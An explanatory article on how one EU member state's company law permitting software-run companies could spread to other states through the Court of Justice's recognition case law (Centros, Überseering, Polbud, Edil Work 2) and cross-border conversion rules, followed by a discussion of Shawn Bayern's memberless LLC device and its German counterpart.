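# How one EU member state's AI law can spread across the European Union

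## How law-making power is divided between the EU and its member states

The European Union has 27 member states and makes law only in the fields that those states have assigned to it by treaty. The AI Act of 2024 sets common EU rules for AI systems and models, but national law still governs most questions about who may found a company, who must manage it and who pays when it causes harm. A single state can therefore change the legal position of AI within its borders, and under some conditions the change also affects the other 26.

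*Free Movement of Algorithms* (Burri, 2017) argues that once an AI system has legal personality under one member state's law, the EU treaties require the other states to recognise that personality and allow them to act against it only in narrow circumstances. Suppose that one member state amends its company law so that software may run a company with no human director. A founder registers such a company there, and within weeks it is selling to customers in the rest of the EU, where no parliament has voted on the matter and some would have refused. On this reading of the treaties, the other states would have to accept the company.

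Legal personality is the legal capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in one's own name. Human beings have it automatically, while a company gets it from a state's law, usually when it is registered. The example therefore doesn't need a law declaring software a person, because the company is the legal person and the software only runs it.

### What the EU may legislate on

Every power of the EU comes from treaties that all the member states have ratified. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes three principles that limit these powers. Under conferral, the EU has only the authority that the treaties give it. Under subsidiarity, where either the EU or the member states could act, the EU acts only if it can do so more effectively. Under proportionality, it may do no more than the treaties' aims require. In a few fields, such as the customs union and monetary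 policy for the euro countries, only the EU may legislate. In others, such as education and culture, it can support what national governments do but cannot pass laws in their place.

The EU and its member states share power over much of economic law. Article 4 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists the internal market, the EU's area of free trade and movement, as a shared power, so a state may legislate there to the extent that the EU has not. Company law is national largely because the EU regulates much less of it than it could, which leaves the rest to national parliaments until the EU acts.

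The EU can step in more easily on some subjects than on others. Under Article 114 of the treaty, the elected European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, can align national rules for the sake of the internal market. They do this by the ordinary legislative procedure, in which no single government has a veto. But Article 114 excludes tax, the free movement of persons and the rights of employees. National laws that fall outside Article 114 but directly affect the internal market can be aligned under Article 115, which requires every government in the Council to agree.

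Article 117 of the treaty also requires a state planning a law that might distort competition in the internal market to consult the Commission, which then recommends how to avoid the distortion. The recommendation has little force, since the main consequence of ignoring it is that other states need not change their own laws to remove the distortion. If consultation fails to remove an existing distortion, Article 116 provides for directives against it. Both articles are about competition, but a law letting software run companies might raise other concerns for governments, such as who is responsible for a crime.

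### Regulations, directives and the Court of Justice

EU legislation comes mainly in two forms. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state, much as a national statute would. A directive binds states to a result but leaves them the choice of form and methods, according to *European Union directives* on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal. Each state must pass its own law to achieve that result, generally within two years, so one directive can produce 27 somewhat different national laws. If a state fails to pass such a law, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, which may impose fines.

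The Court of Justice in Luxembourg has the final say on what the treaties and EU legislation mean. Many of its cases begin when a national judge, unsure how EU law applies to a dispute, refers a question to the Court. The answer binds the courts of all the member states, according to *European Company Law*, a set of university lecture slides by Giulia Serafin. A dispute between one small company and one national registry can therefore settle the law for the whole EU, as the Centros case did in 1999.

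The Court also matters where the EU has passed no legislation, because member states must still respect the rights in the treaties when they use their own powers. The most important of these rights for companies is freedom of establishment, the right to set up and run a business in another member state. Article 49 prohibits restrictions on it. Article 54 extends it to companies "formed in accordance with the law of a Member State" that have their registered office, central administration or principal place of business in the EU, but not to non-profit bodies.

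Because of the wording of Article 54, one state's choice could have effects beyond its borders. National law sets the requirements for forming a company, and EU law then gives a company formed under that law a right it can use against other states.

### Floors and ceilings

Harmonisation means replacing national rules with common EU rules or aligning them, and it can be more or less strict. Minimum harmonisation sets a floor. In workplace safety, for example, states may protect workers more strictly than the directives require but not less strictly, according to *National legislation on safety and health at work*, a guide from EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. An example closer to AI is the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers people who find work through apps. It sets minimum standards and regulates algorithmic management, the use of software to direct and assess workers,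 according to EU-OSHA's summary of Directive 2024/2831 (2024). Its Article 26 deals with national rules that are more favourable to those workers. EU Monitor's record of Directive 2024/2831 (2024) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for governments to write the directive into national law.

Full harmonisation also stops states from setting stricter rules than the EU's. Article 3 of the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (2024), forbids states to keep or introduce rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own. The directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A government therefore cannot make liability for defective software more lenient to attract AI developers, or stricter out of caution.

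The ceiling applies only to matters the directive covers. Under the directive, natural persons can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The directive does not affect national rules on breach of contract, or on liability for reasons other than a defect. If a company run by software places an order that ruins a trading partner, without causing injury or physical damage, the partner's claim depends on national law.

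### Why so much remains national

The Commission tried to align part of that national law. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have adapted the rules on non-contractual liability to cases involving AI. The European Parliament's internal market committee considered the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. The Commission withdrew the proposal, and the withdrawal was officially published on 6 October 2025, according to *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), a notice from EAPIL, an association of private international lawyers. A person who claims that someone used an AI system carelessly, rather than that the product was defective, must therefore still rely mainly on national law.

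The EU has done more in company law, but unevenly. According to the European Parliament's fact sheet *Company Law* (2024), there is no codified European company law, but there are minimum standards on matters such as disclosure, mergers and shareholders' rights. EU law requires public limited companies, the form most large listed firms use, to have at least €25,000 in capital. It sets no common minimum for the smaller private company, the form a founder experimenting with software management would probably choose.

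Attempts to go further have been slow. Negotiations on the European Company, an EU-wide form for larger businesses, lasted 30 years. The Commission proposed a form for small private companies in 2008 and withdrew it in 2014 amid concern in the Parliament about workers' seats on company boards. A proposal on companies with a single shareholder met similar objections from trade unions and ended in 2018. Company law in many states also settles how much say employees have, and governments are reluctant to renegotiate this. *Regime change instead of business as usual*, a paper from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, cites resistance to ceding powers as one reason that efforts to harmonise company, tax and insolvency law have stalled.

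Agreeing EU law on tax is harder still, because the treaties give the EU no explicit power over direct taxes, and company tax measures have usually relied on Article 115, which requires unanimity. The European Parliament's *Direct taxation* traces proposals for harmonisation back to 1962. By 1980 the Commission thought that harmonisation would probably fail, and the Council did not agree on the Commission's 2011 and 2016 plans for a common way of calculating taxable profit. The governments did reach unanimity in 2022, when they adopted a directive on a 15% minimum effective tax for large multinational groups. But that directive came out of a worldwide agreement, and national parliaments still make most decisions on how to tax a company.

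Member states decide who counts as a legal person among the companies they register, but the EU has created legal persons too, including the European Company and a European form of cooperative. It has never granted personality to a machine as such. The European Parliament suggested "e-personhood" for robots in a report of May 2016, but Burri thought the idea would probably fail, because the EU lacked the legislative power and the necessary consensus might never form. The EU may not lack the power entirely, since a "flexibility clause" in the treaties allows it to act outside its normal fields under strict conditions. Those conditions include unanimity, however, while a state acting alone under its own company law needs nobody else's consent.

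### Which state's law applies to a company

A company's home state is the member state where it is registered or licensed, and a host state is another member state where it does business. When a company does business across a border, courts need to know which state's company law applies to it. The incorporation rule applies the law of the state where the company was registered, while the competing real seat rule applies the law of the state from which it is actually run.

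Suppose two founders register a small design firm in Dublin and run it from an office in Munich. Ireland is the firm's home state and Germany a host state. A judge using the incorporation rule applies Irish company law because the firm is registered in Ireland, and the firm is a valid Irish company. Under the real seat rule, a judge applies German company law because the firm is run from Munich. Since the founders never registered it as a German company or met the German conditions for forming one, under the strict version of this rule it has no legal personality as a limited company, and they may have to pay its debts themselves.

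Common law countries such as Ireland traditionally used the incorporation rule, while Germany, France, Italy and most of continental Europe preferred the real seat, according to Max-EuP's *Company Law (International)*, an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law. Under pressure from the Court of Justice, the continental states have since moved towards the incorporation rule for companies from elsewhere in the EU. But only eleven of the present member states have a clear incorporation rule without exceptions, according to the academic paper *Making the Case for a Rome V Regulation*, which draws on a 2017 study for the Commission by Carsten Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues. Legal experts could not establish that Poland or Portugal followed the rule. The choice of court can still affect which law a company must obey.

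The real seat rule would be awkward to apply to a company run by software, because the rule depends on there being a head office where people make decisions. If the software runs on rented servers in several countries, a court might have to look instead for whoever configures or pays for it, and that may be more than one person or company.

### How one state's choice reaches the others

A national choice about AI can spread through the EU by five routes:

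- Compulsory recognition: EU law obliges host states to accept a company that its home state has validly formed.
- Founders' choice of registration: people who can pick among national laws register where the rules suit them, and other states may then change their own laws to attract or keep companies.
- Remote access: a state opens its legal services online, so that someone living abroad can found and run a company there without moving.
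- Single licences: one state's authority approves a business, and the approval is valid in all the others.
- Copying: other governments, or the EU itself, adopt a rule that one state tried first.

These routes differ in how much choice they leave the receiving state. Compulsory recognition and single licences bind it. A registry that refuses a foreign company it must accept is breaking EU law, and a court can order it to accept the company. No state is obliged to copy another's law. Founders' choice and remote access bring companies to a state's register without any other parliament having to change its statutes, but much of their value depends on recognition. For example, a company that someone in Lyon founds online in Estonia is of little use in Lyon unless France accepts it.

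Rules on minimum capital, the sum that founders must put into a new company, show how the same events can oblige a state to accept another state's companies and also lead it to imitate that state's law. After the Centros ruling, Denmark had to register the branch of a British company whose founders had avoided the Danish minimum. The ruling did not require Denmark or any other state to lower the minimum for its own companies, but many states reduced or abolished it after continental founders began registering in Britain. *Making the Case for a Rome V Regulation* treats this sequence as possible evidence of competition between legal systems.

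Legal obligation and imitation need different proof. A court judgment or an EU statute is enough to establish that a state must accept something. Showing that a state imitated another requires knowing why its parliament acted, because a parliament may cut capital requirements simply to encourage more small businesses. A government that imitates also remains free to copy only part of a foreign law, wait to see how that law works, or repeal its own version later.

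## When a company formed in one state must be accepted in the others

The EU treaties give companies freedom of establishment, but no article expressly orders one member state to recognise another's companies. The original treaty left governments to negotiate agreements on mutual recognition where necessary. They signed a convention in Brussels in 1968, but it never entered into force. The Court of Justice instead developed the duty to recognise companies from other member states, in rulings between 1988 and 2024 that interpret what are now Articles 49 and 54. Several involve British companies, because the United Kingdom was a member state until 2020.

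### Daily Mail: leaving the home state

Daily Mail and General Trust, a British investment company, applied in 1984 to move its central management to the Netherlands while remaining a company under British law. The European Court of Justice (1988) recorded that its main reason was tax. The company wanted to sell assets that had risen greatly in value and buy back its own shares with the proceeds. Britain taxed companies that had their central management there. After the move, the company would owe only Dutch tax, and only on gains made since its arrival. But it needed consent from the British Treasury, which wanted it to sell at least some of the assets before moving. The company sued.

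In answer to a question from the English High Court, the Court of Justice held that freedom of establishment does not give a company the right to move its central management to another member state. Companies, unlike people, are "creatures of national law" and exist only through the legislation that governs how they are formed and run. Some states wound up a company that moved its head office abroad, while others allowed the move on certain conditions. The treaty had not settled these differences, so the Court left them to future legislation or agreements. The company in this case could still open Dutch branches and subsidiaries, or wind itself up and re-form as a Dutch company after settling its British tax.

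The ruling dealt only with a company's relationship to the state where it was formed. It remained unclear for another eleven years whether a different state could refuse to accept a company that was valid in its home state.

### Centros: choosing the lighter law

In May 1992 Mr and Mrs Bryde, a Danish couple living in Denmark, registered a private limited company called Centros in England and Wales. They never paid in its £100 capital, which British law allowed because it set no minimum. Mrs Bryde was the director, and the registered office was the home of a friend of Mr Bryde. The company never traded. These facts come from *Centros Ltd v Erhvervs* (1999), the European Court of Justice judgment on which most of the later rulings build.

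That summer Mrs Bryde asked the Danish Trade and Companies Board to register a branch of Centros in Denmark. Danish law required a private company to have at least 200,000 kroner in paid-up capital, about two hundred times the nominal capital of Centros. The Board refused because it thought the couple were setting up their main business in Denmark, not a branch, and had formed the company in England to avoid the Danish minimum. It admitted it would have registered the branch if Centros had done any business in Britain. A Danish court upheld the refusal in 1995. On appeal, the supreme court asked the Court of Justice whether the refusal was compatible with freedom of establishment.

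The Danish government argued that the treaty did not apply, since the case was about Danes doing business in Denmark. The Court held that a company formed in one member state that wants a branch in another is in a cross-border situation, even if its founders created it only for that purpose and will do all their business in the second state. Nobody denied that the Brydes wanted to avoid the Danish minimum, but the Court said their motive was relevant to the separate question of what Denmark could do to prevent evasion of its laws.

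A national court may deny the benefit of EU freedoms to people who use them abusively or fraudulently, but it must decide case by case, on objective evidence, and in light of the purpose of the freedom. Freedom of establishment is meant to let companies formed in one member state do business in others through branches. The rules the Brydes had avoided concerned the formation of companies, not the conduct of a particular trade or profession. The Court concluded that choosing the state with the least restrictive company law and opening branches elsewhere "cannot, in itself, constitute an abuse". The words "in itself" mean that a court could still find abuse if there were further evidence, such as evidence of a plan to cheat creditors.

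### How a state can justify a restriction

The treaty lets states treat foreigners differently on grounds of public policy, public security or public health. According to Tullio, in *Cross-Border Mobility of Companies in the European Union*, the Court reads this exception narrowly and requires a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Denmark's concern for creditors did not qualify. The Court therefore turned to a broader test, often called the Gebhard test after a ruling of 1995. It can be set out as five questions:

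1. Does the measure restrict freedom of establishment? Anything that hinders the use of the freedom, or makes it less attractive, counts.
2. Does it serve an overriding public interest?
3. Does the state apply it without discrimination?
4. Is it suitable for achieving its aim?
5. Does it go no further than necessary?

A restriction is lawful only if the answer to each of questions 2 to 5 is yes.

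The Danish refusal was a restriction because it prevented Centros from operating through a Danish branch. Denmark said that it was protecting creditors, especially public ones, which, unlike private creditors, could not demand guarantees before a company ran up debts to them. The European Court of Justice found the refusal unsuitable for that aim, though it did not reject the aim itself or base its decision on discrimination. Denmark would have registered the branch if Centros had traded in Britain, even though Danish creditors might have run the same risk. Creditors could also see that they were dealing with an English company, and EU rules on annual accounts and branches gave them some protection.

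The refusal also went further than necessary. Denmark could, for instance, have given public creditors a legal right to obtain guarantees. It could still penalise the company or its owners if it showed that they were trying to evade their debts. But fighting fraud could not justify a practice of refusing to register such branches.

### Überseering: the right to exist in court

Überseering, a Dutch company, owned land in Düsseldorf. In 1992 it hired a German firm, NCC, to refurbish a garage and motel there, and later complained of defective paintwork. Two Germans living in Düsseldorf bought all its shares in 1994. When the company sued NCC for about 1.16 million marks, the German courts dismissed the case without ruling on the paintwork. They applied the real seat rule, reasoning that the company was now run from Düsseldorf and had no legal capacity to sue because it had never been formed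 under German law. The European Court of Justice's *Überseering BV v Nordic Construction Company Baumanagement GmbH (NCC)* (2002) records that a Düsseldorf court had nonetheless allowed the company to be sued and ordered it to pay architects' fees.

Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice whether freedom of establishment allowed this result. The German, Italian and Spanish governments relied on Daily Mail to argue that Germany could apply its own rule, because companies exist only under national law and the treaty left the transfer of their seats to future agreements. The Court replied that Daily Mail concerned only a company's relations with its home state. It held that because Dutch law still treated Überseering as a valid company, requiring it to reincorporate in Germany would be an "outright negation of freedom of establishment".

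Germany also argued that the real seat rule protected creditors, minority shareholders, tax revenue and employees' right to sit on company boards. The Court accepted that such interests might justify restrictions in some circumstances, but held that they could not justify denying a validly formed company its legal capacity. A host state must recognise the capacity the company has under its home state's law.

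Centros concerned the registration of a branch. In Überseering, the Court of Justice held more generally that a company can't exercise its freedom of establishment in another member state unless that state recognises it. During the case, the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces the internal market rules in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, argued that a company's real centre was becoming harder to identify in a computerised economy.

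### Inspire Art: conditions attached to recognition

The Netherlands recognised foreign companies but imposed extra conditions on some. A 1997 statute covered "formally foreign" companies, meaning those registered abroad that did almost all their business in the Netherlands and had no real link with the state of registration. These companies had to describe themselves as formally foreign and meet the Dutch minimum capital requirement. Their directors were personally liable until the companies complied.

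Inspire Art, an English company, dealt in art objects through a branch in Amsterdam. The local chamber of commerce wanted the company's entry in the register to carry the label, and Inspire Art objected. A Dutch court asked the Court of Justice whether the statute's conditions were compatible with EU law.

In 2003 the Court ruled that the Netherlands could not apply its rules on minimum capital and directors' liability to such a company. Neither protecting creditors nor preventing abuse justified them. Requiring the label was also unlawful, because an EU directive already listed what a state could require a foreign company's branch to disclose. After this ruling, a host state could no longer accept a foreign company and then impose the local rules that its founders had avoided.

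### Cadbury Schweppes: when an arrangement is artificial

The confectionery group Cadbury Schweppes had finance subsidiaries in Dublin, where a special regime taxed their profits at 10%. British law allowed the tax authority to tax a British parent company on the profits of a subsidiary it controlled in a low-tax country. The group argued that the law penalised it for using its freedom of establishment, and a British tribunal referred the question to the European Court of Justice.

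In 2006 the Court held that setting up a subsidiary in another member state to pay less tax is not in itself abuse, just as choosing a lighter company law was not abuse in Centros. But a state may act against "wholly artificial arrangements" whose purpose is to escape tax that would normally be due. To decide whether an arrangement is artificial, the authorities must look beyond motive to facts that outsiders can check, such as whether the subsidiary has premises, staff and equipment. If the subsidiary really does business in the other state, the British rule cannot apply, even if the group went there for the tax rate.

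In 2009, the English Court of Appeal read this distinction into British tax law. In *Vodafone 2*, summarised in Inner Temple Library's *freedom of establishment*, the court interpreted the statute as exempting a subsidiary that is actually established in another state and carries on "genuine economic activities there".

### Cartesio and VALE: moving and converting

By 2008 the Court had greatly weakened the power of host states, and many lawyers wondered whether Daily Mail still held. In Cartesio, a Hungarian firm wanted to move its principal place of business to Italy while remaining under Hungarian law. The Hungarian authorities refused to register the change because a firm formed under Hungarian law had to keep its seat in Hungary. According to Tullio, the Court upheld both the refusal and the main point of Daily Mail.

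The Court added a qualification, although the case did not require one. A company may want to become a company of the state it moves to, which is called a cross-border conversion. If that state's law permits the conversion, the home state may not force the company to wind up first.

In VALE, decided in 2012, an Italian company left the Italian register and tried to continue as a Hungarian company with the same legal personality. Hungarian law let domestic companies convert from one form to another but made no provision for foreign ones, and the authorities refused to allow this. The Court held that a state that allows its own companies to convert cannot generally deny this to companies from other member states. The state may apply its own formation rules to the incoming company, but those rules must not be less favourable than the rules for similar domestic conversions, or make conversion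 practically impossible or excessively difficult.

### Why home states have more power than host states

Cartesio and Überseering both rest on the premise that a company exists only under the law that formed it. The home state may therefore decide what links with its territory a company needs to be formed and to keep its status. It may require only a registered office, or a head office as well. A host state did not create the company, so it has no such say over the company's existence.

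Ireland could require Irish companies to keep their head offices in Ireland, and the design firm registered in Dublin and run from Munich would then have to comply or risk losing its Irish status. Germany can require German companies to keep their head offices in Germany, but it cannot treat the Irish firm as non-existent just because its founders work in Munich.

Tullio criticises the fact that, under this arrangement, a home state can still stop its companies from using part of their freedom of establishment. The duty to accept companies formed elsewhere matters more for the spread of national rules. A state with lenient rules on forming companies can create companies that all the others must accept, and states with stricter rules can enforce them only on companies that use their own registers. Unless the EU legislates, only the lenient state can tighten the conditions on which its companies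 exist.

### Polbud: does a company need real activity at home?

In 2011 the shareholders of Polbud, a Polish limited company, decided to move its registered office to Luxembourg. In May 2013 it became a Luxembourg company called Consoil Geotechnik. When it asked to leave the Polish register, the registry demanded documents showing that it had gone through liquidation, which involves settling debts and selling assets. The company refused because it was continuing to exist under Luxembourg law.

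The European Court of Justice's *Polbud* (2017) extended freedom of establishment to a conversion in which a company moves only its registered office, provided that it meets the destination state's conditions. This applied even if the company did all its business in Poland. Poland's supreme court had asked its questions on the assumption that the head office would stay in Poland. The company disputed this, saying it had meant to move both offices, but the Court of Justice answered the questions as put because national courts establish the facts in such cases.

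The Court then considered whether the restriction was justified. Poland could protect creditors, minority shareholders and employees, but its law required liquidation in every case, even when none of them was at risk. Bank guarantees, for example, could have protected creditors while restricting the company less. The Polish government also argued that liquidation prevented abuse, but the Court replied that a general duty to liquidate amounted to presuming abuse by every company that left.

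This ruling is hard to reconcile with Cadbury Schweppes, where the Court said that establishment presupposes genuine economic activity in the state where a company sets itself up. Max-EuP 2012's *Freedom of Establishment* traces the definition behind this requirement, the actual pursuit of an economic activity through a fixed establishment, to the Court's 1991 Factortame ruling. The Court repeated that definition in VALE. In her non-binding opinion to the judges in Polbud, Advocate General Juliane Kokott would have protected a conversion only if the company actually established itself in Luxembourg for genuine business, or intended to. The judges did not adopt that condition. The day after the ruling, Corporate Finance Lab, a blog on company and finance law, concluded that freedom of establishment requires no genuine economic activity.

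The outcomes can be reconciled because the companies were avoiding different things. The treaty lets a founder choose a lighter company law, but a group that moves profits to an empty subsidiary may escape tax on business it did elsewhere. A tax authority may therefore disregard a letterbox company when calculating tax, while the company registry must still accept it as a legal person. The European Court of Justice's definitions are harder to reconcile, because the same treaty articles applied in both cases and the Court did not mention Cadbury Schweppes in Polbud.

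For company law, EU law does not require a company to do business in the state where it is registered, although that state may require this of its own companies. There may be an exception for companies run entirely from outside the EU. In Überseering, Spain relied on a 1961 EU programme that referred to a "real and continuous link" with a member state's economy. The European Court of Justice replied that the programme required this link only if a company had nothing but its registered office in what is now the EU. Überseering also had its head office there, so the Court did not need to decide how much force the condition still had.

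### Directive 2019/2121 and its check for abuse

The Court of Justice confirmed in Polbud that companies could convert across borders, but national procedures varied and some states had none. Directive 2019/2121 created a common procedure for limited liability companies, which member states had to write into national law by 31 January 2023. The directive gave companies and registries a more predictable way to handle conversions, though, as Tullio points out, it did not create the right to convert. A converting company must move at least its registered office, and it keeps its legal personality throughout.

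The company's management first draws up a plan and explains its consequences to shareholders and employees. The shareholders then vote. Those who vote against the move can give up their shares for cash, and creditors who consider the plan's safeguards inadequate can ask for better ones. Other rules protect employees' existing rights to board seats. An authority in the state of departure checks the operation and issues a certificate. The destination state must accept the certificate as proof that the company has completed the steps required at home, but it applies its own rules on formation before registering the company.

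The state of departure checks for abuse. Under Article 86m, its authority must refuse the certificate if it finds that the conversion has a criminal purpose, or an abusive or fraudulent one aimed at evading or circumventing EU or national law. The authority normally has three months to decide. If it has serious doubts, it can investigate for up to three more months and consult an independent expert.

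The directive's preamble lists facts that may help the authority identify abuse, including the company's turnover, number of employees, tax residence and the location of its assets. No single fact is decisive. If the company will have its management or business in the destination state, the authority may take this as a sign that there is no abuse. It cannot presume abuse just because a company moves only its registered office, since the Court rejected that presumption in Polbud. The directive does not make clear how much a lack of real activity may count when combined with other facts.

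The check also has a large gap, because it applies only to existing companies that convert. If the Brydes were starting out today, they could register a new company in another member state and open a branch in Denmark without any authority examining their plan under Article 86m.

### Edil Work 2: what remains of the real seat rule

Überseering required states to recognise foreign companies but did not settle which law governed every aspect of their management. According to EAPIL's *A Conflict-of-Laws Rule for Companies at Last?*, most member states recognised companies from elsewhere in the EU but kept the real seat theory. The Court dealt with this combination in 2024, in a dispute over a castle near Rome.

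The castle was the only asset of an Italian company, which in 2004 moved its registered office to Luxembourg and became a Luxembourg company, STE. It continued to run the castle in Italy. In 2010 its sole director gave broad powers to an agent who was neither a shareholder nor a director. Two years later the agent transferred the castle to another company, S.T., which passed it on to a third, Edil Work 2. STE then sued in Rome to get the castle back. Although it was now a Luxembourg company, it relied on Italian law. It argued that the agent's appointment was invalid because a board could delegate its powers only to its own members (Koster 2024, *Hof van Justitie EU en de vestigingsvrijheid van vennootschappen*).

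An Italian statute applied Italian law to foreign companies whose main activity was in Italy. Italy's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice whether it could apply that statute to the management of a Luxembourg company. The Court held that a state may not do this as a general rule. Such a company might have to follow two sets of management rules at once, which restricts freedom of establishment by making it less attractive.

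Italy argued that the statute protected shareholders, creditors and employees. The Court accepted the aim but found that the statute went too far because it applied automatically. Whether an act of management endangers anyone depends on the kind of act and on who owns the company, and the home state's law may already provide protection. Italy also argued that the statute prevented artificial arrangements. The Court rejected this argument, as it had rejected Poland's in Polbud, because the statute presumed abuse.

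Gilles Cuniberti objected, in a comment on the EAPIL article, that Luxembourg also applies the real seat rule, so its courts would have referred the matter to Italian law. On his account, STE would have had only one set of rules to follow. The Court did not examine Luxembourg's rules on this. If Cuniberti is right, the double burden the ruling rests on did not exist in this case, although it could arise for a company from a state with a pure incorporation rule.

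States may still apply the real seat rule to their own companies and to companies from outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). According to *Immovable Castles, Movable Companies and the Real Seat Criterion in Troubles*, the ruling lets a host state apply its company law to companies from other states in the area only through overriding mandatory provisions, such as rules that protect creditors, workers and minority shareholders. According to the EAPIL article, the interests that the Court recognises should not be equated with the "overriding mandatory rules" of EU private international law. Legislatures and courts will probably have to identify the protective rules in their company law and show in each case that an overriding interest is at stake.

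De Brauw's *MvO Article* (2025), by lawyers at a Dutch firm, argues that the incorporation rule can also conflict with freedom of establishment in some circumstances.

Recognition does not exempt a company from the rest of the host state's law. In Centros, the Court of Justice distinguished rules on forming companies from rules on carrying on a trade or profession. If a client sues the Irish design firm in Munich over a badly designed shop, the firm cannot avoid German safety rules because it is registered in Dublin. But if the dispute is over whether its director had the power to sign the contract, the court must generally start from Irish company law.

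## How a company could be run by software with no human members

Member states have to recognise a company only if it was validly formed under the law of one of them. Companies run by software can therefore spread across the EU only if at least one member state's law allows them. People use "AI-run company" for four arrangements that differ greatly in law. Here, a company's "members" are its owners.

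- Software used by human directors: people hold every legal office and leave some or most of the work to a program.
- Software as a director: the program itself holds the office of director or manager, while people or other companies own the business.
- A memberless company: the company continues to exist with no owner and acts as its founding documents or software direct.
- Personality granted to the AI: the law makes the AI system itself a legal person, without a company around it.

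### Software as a tool and software as a director

Human directors can already leave a great deal to software. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop opened as an experiment in April 2026, where an AI agent called Luna chooses stock, sets prices and hires employees. Using AI does not in itself require a new kind of company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Can Autonomous Corporations Teach Us About Legal Personhood?* (2021) argues that a corporation that uses AI only to save costs keeps its ordinary legal status.

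Bayern, Burri and colleagues warn in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017) that directors who routinely consult a program may come to defer to it, much as people in self-driving cars stop paying attention to the road. Outsiders may find it hard to tell when directors have started deferring to the program.

Some firms have gone further and given a program a title. A venture fund in Hong Kong put VITAL, a machine-learning program, on its board in 2014, according to Jain in *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?* But a fund cannot make a program a legal director by its own decision. In the United States, the managers of a corporation must be human, while other types of firm may also appoint legal persons, such as another company, according to *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* A program is neither a human nor a legal person, so it could hold such a post only if a statute allowed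 it.

A draft law in Delaware would let software run a company with no human members. It would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company" with an AI agent as its legally recognised manager, for trials under state supervision. The company would be a legal person, according to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026). Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the draft in the state's legislature as of 19 November 2026.

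### Bayern's device

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already allows a company with no human owner or manager. His device uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible form that depends mostly on a private contract called the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC with a US state and becomes its only member.
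2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC will act as a particular program determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property that the program needs.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

The LLC remains a legal person, and the program determines how the LLC uses its powers. The program does not need to be intelligent. Bayern and colleagues imagine an online storage service that takes payments, rents space from a provider such as Amazon and answers customers automatically. The company would need a way to hire a lawyer, since it would lose by default if it failed to answer a lawsuit, but the founder could put one on retainer before leaving.

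The second step relies on freedom of contract. A contract can make people's obligations depend on any outcome that a court can verify, such as a published interest rate. Bayern argues that a program's output is such an outcome, so an operating agreement can adopt it as the company's decision.

The fourth step is the controversial one. Under the uniform act, a model statute that several states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. The act lists the dissolution rules that founders cannot change, and the 90-day limit is not among them. New York's statute is more explicit, allowing 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. Virginia lets an LLC start without members and sets no default time limit for finding new ones after the last member leaves.

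Legislators had more ordinary situations in mind, such as lawyers registering "shelf" companies for later use, or a family business needing time to find new members after its last owner dies. Bayern's device makes the temporary lack of members permanent. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) also argues that the law may allow this, because a legislature that wanted to prohibit memberless LLCs would have made dissolution mandatory after the 90 days.

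### Would a court allow it?

Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic on how to read the statutes, argues that the courts would not accept an LLC without members. New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", and he reads this to mean that a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute provides for LLCs without members. The wording of the New York statute supports Bayern on this point.

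Scherer also objects more broadly that the result is absurd and that courts would stop it, as they stop other technical abuses of a statute. Bayern replies with the example of a robot's LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the owner. If a court dissolved the LLC, it would have to decide what happens to the house and the money, though nobody had suffered an obvious wrong. Bayern adds that lawyers once saw single-owner companies as a loophole too.

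This second reply is a prediction about how judges would behave, and the example favours Bayern's side. A court might be less patient if the company had defrauded its customers. The neighbours may have no claim, but Bayern accepts that the state could still seek to dissolve the company. Even then, the LLC would continue to exist while someone wound up its affairs, which can take years.

Bayern also describes what a founder could do if a court required an LLC to have members. The founder could set up two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and withdraw from both. Or the founder could recruit 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 to vote against everything. Bayern (2019) asks on an Oxford University law blog whether a company with no members differs from one with thousands of powerless members. These workarounds weaken the case for a simple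 ban on memberless companies, because a company can have human members on paper and still leave every decision to software.

Other critics accept that the device works but object to its consequences. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, wrote that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting Bayern's premises. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) reports that the dangers LoPucki saw included people escaping responsibility for what their software does and using such companies for crime. American courts generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state that formed it, so one state's approval would probably be enough, and both sides have reason to watch the most permissive state.

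### The device under German, Swiss and British law

Bayern and colleagues tried to reproduce the device with European company forms. A German private limited company, or GmbH, needs at least one member when it is formed but can lose that member later, for example by acquiring all its own shares or inheriting them from its sole owner. German lawyers have debated the resulting "no-man" company since 1915, when Max Hachenburg argued that it could last indefinitely. Others consider void any transaction that would create such a company. The prevailing opinion is that the company can exist, but only for a transitional period before it is dissolved.

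Even the lawyers who hold this middle view disagree about how dissolution begins. Some think it starts automatically unless the company resolves to continue, while others think someone must start it. If the others are right, a company with nobody left to act might survive for some time.

One of the main arguments against the no-man company is that it has no body able to make decisions. One reply in the study is that software could make them. But paragraph 6 of the German statute allows only natural persons to be directors. Critics have challenged that rule on constitutional grounds, arguing that legal persons should be eligible too, though the Constitutional Court had recently upheld a similar provision. Even if the challenge succeeded, other companies could become directors, but software could not do so directly because it is not a legal person.

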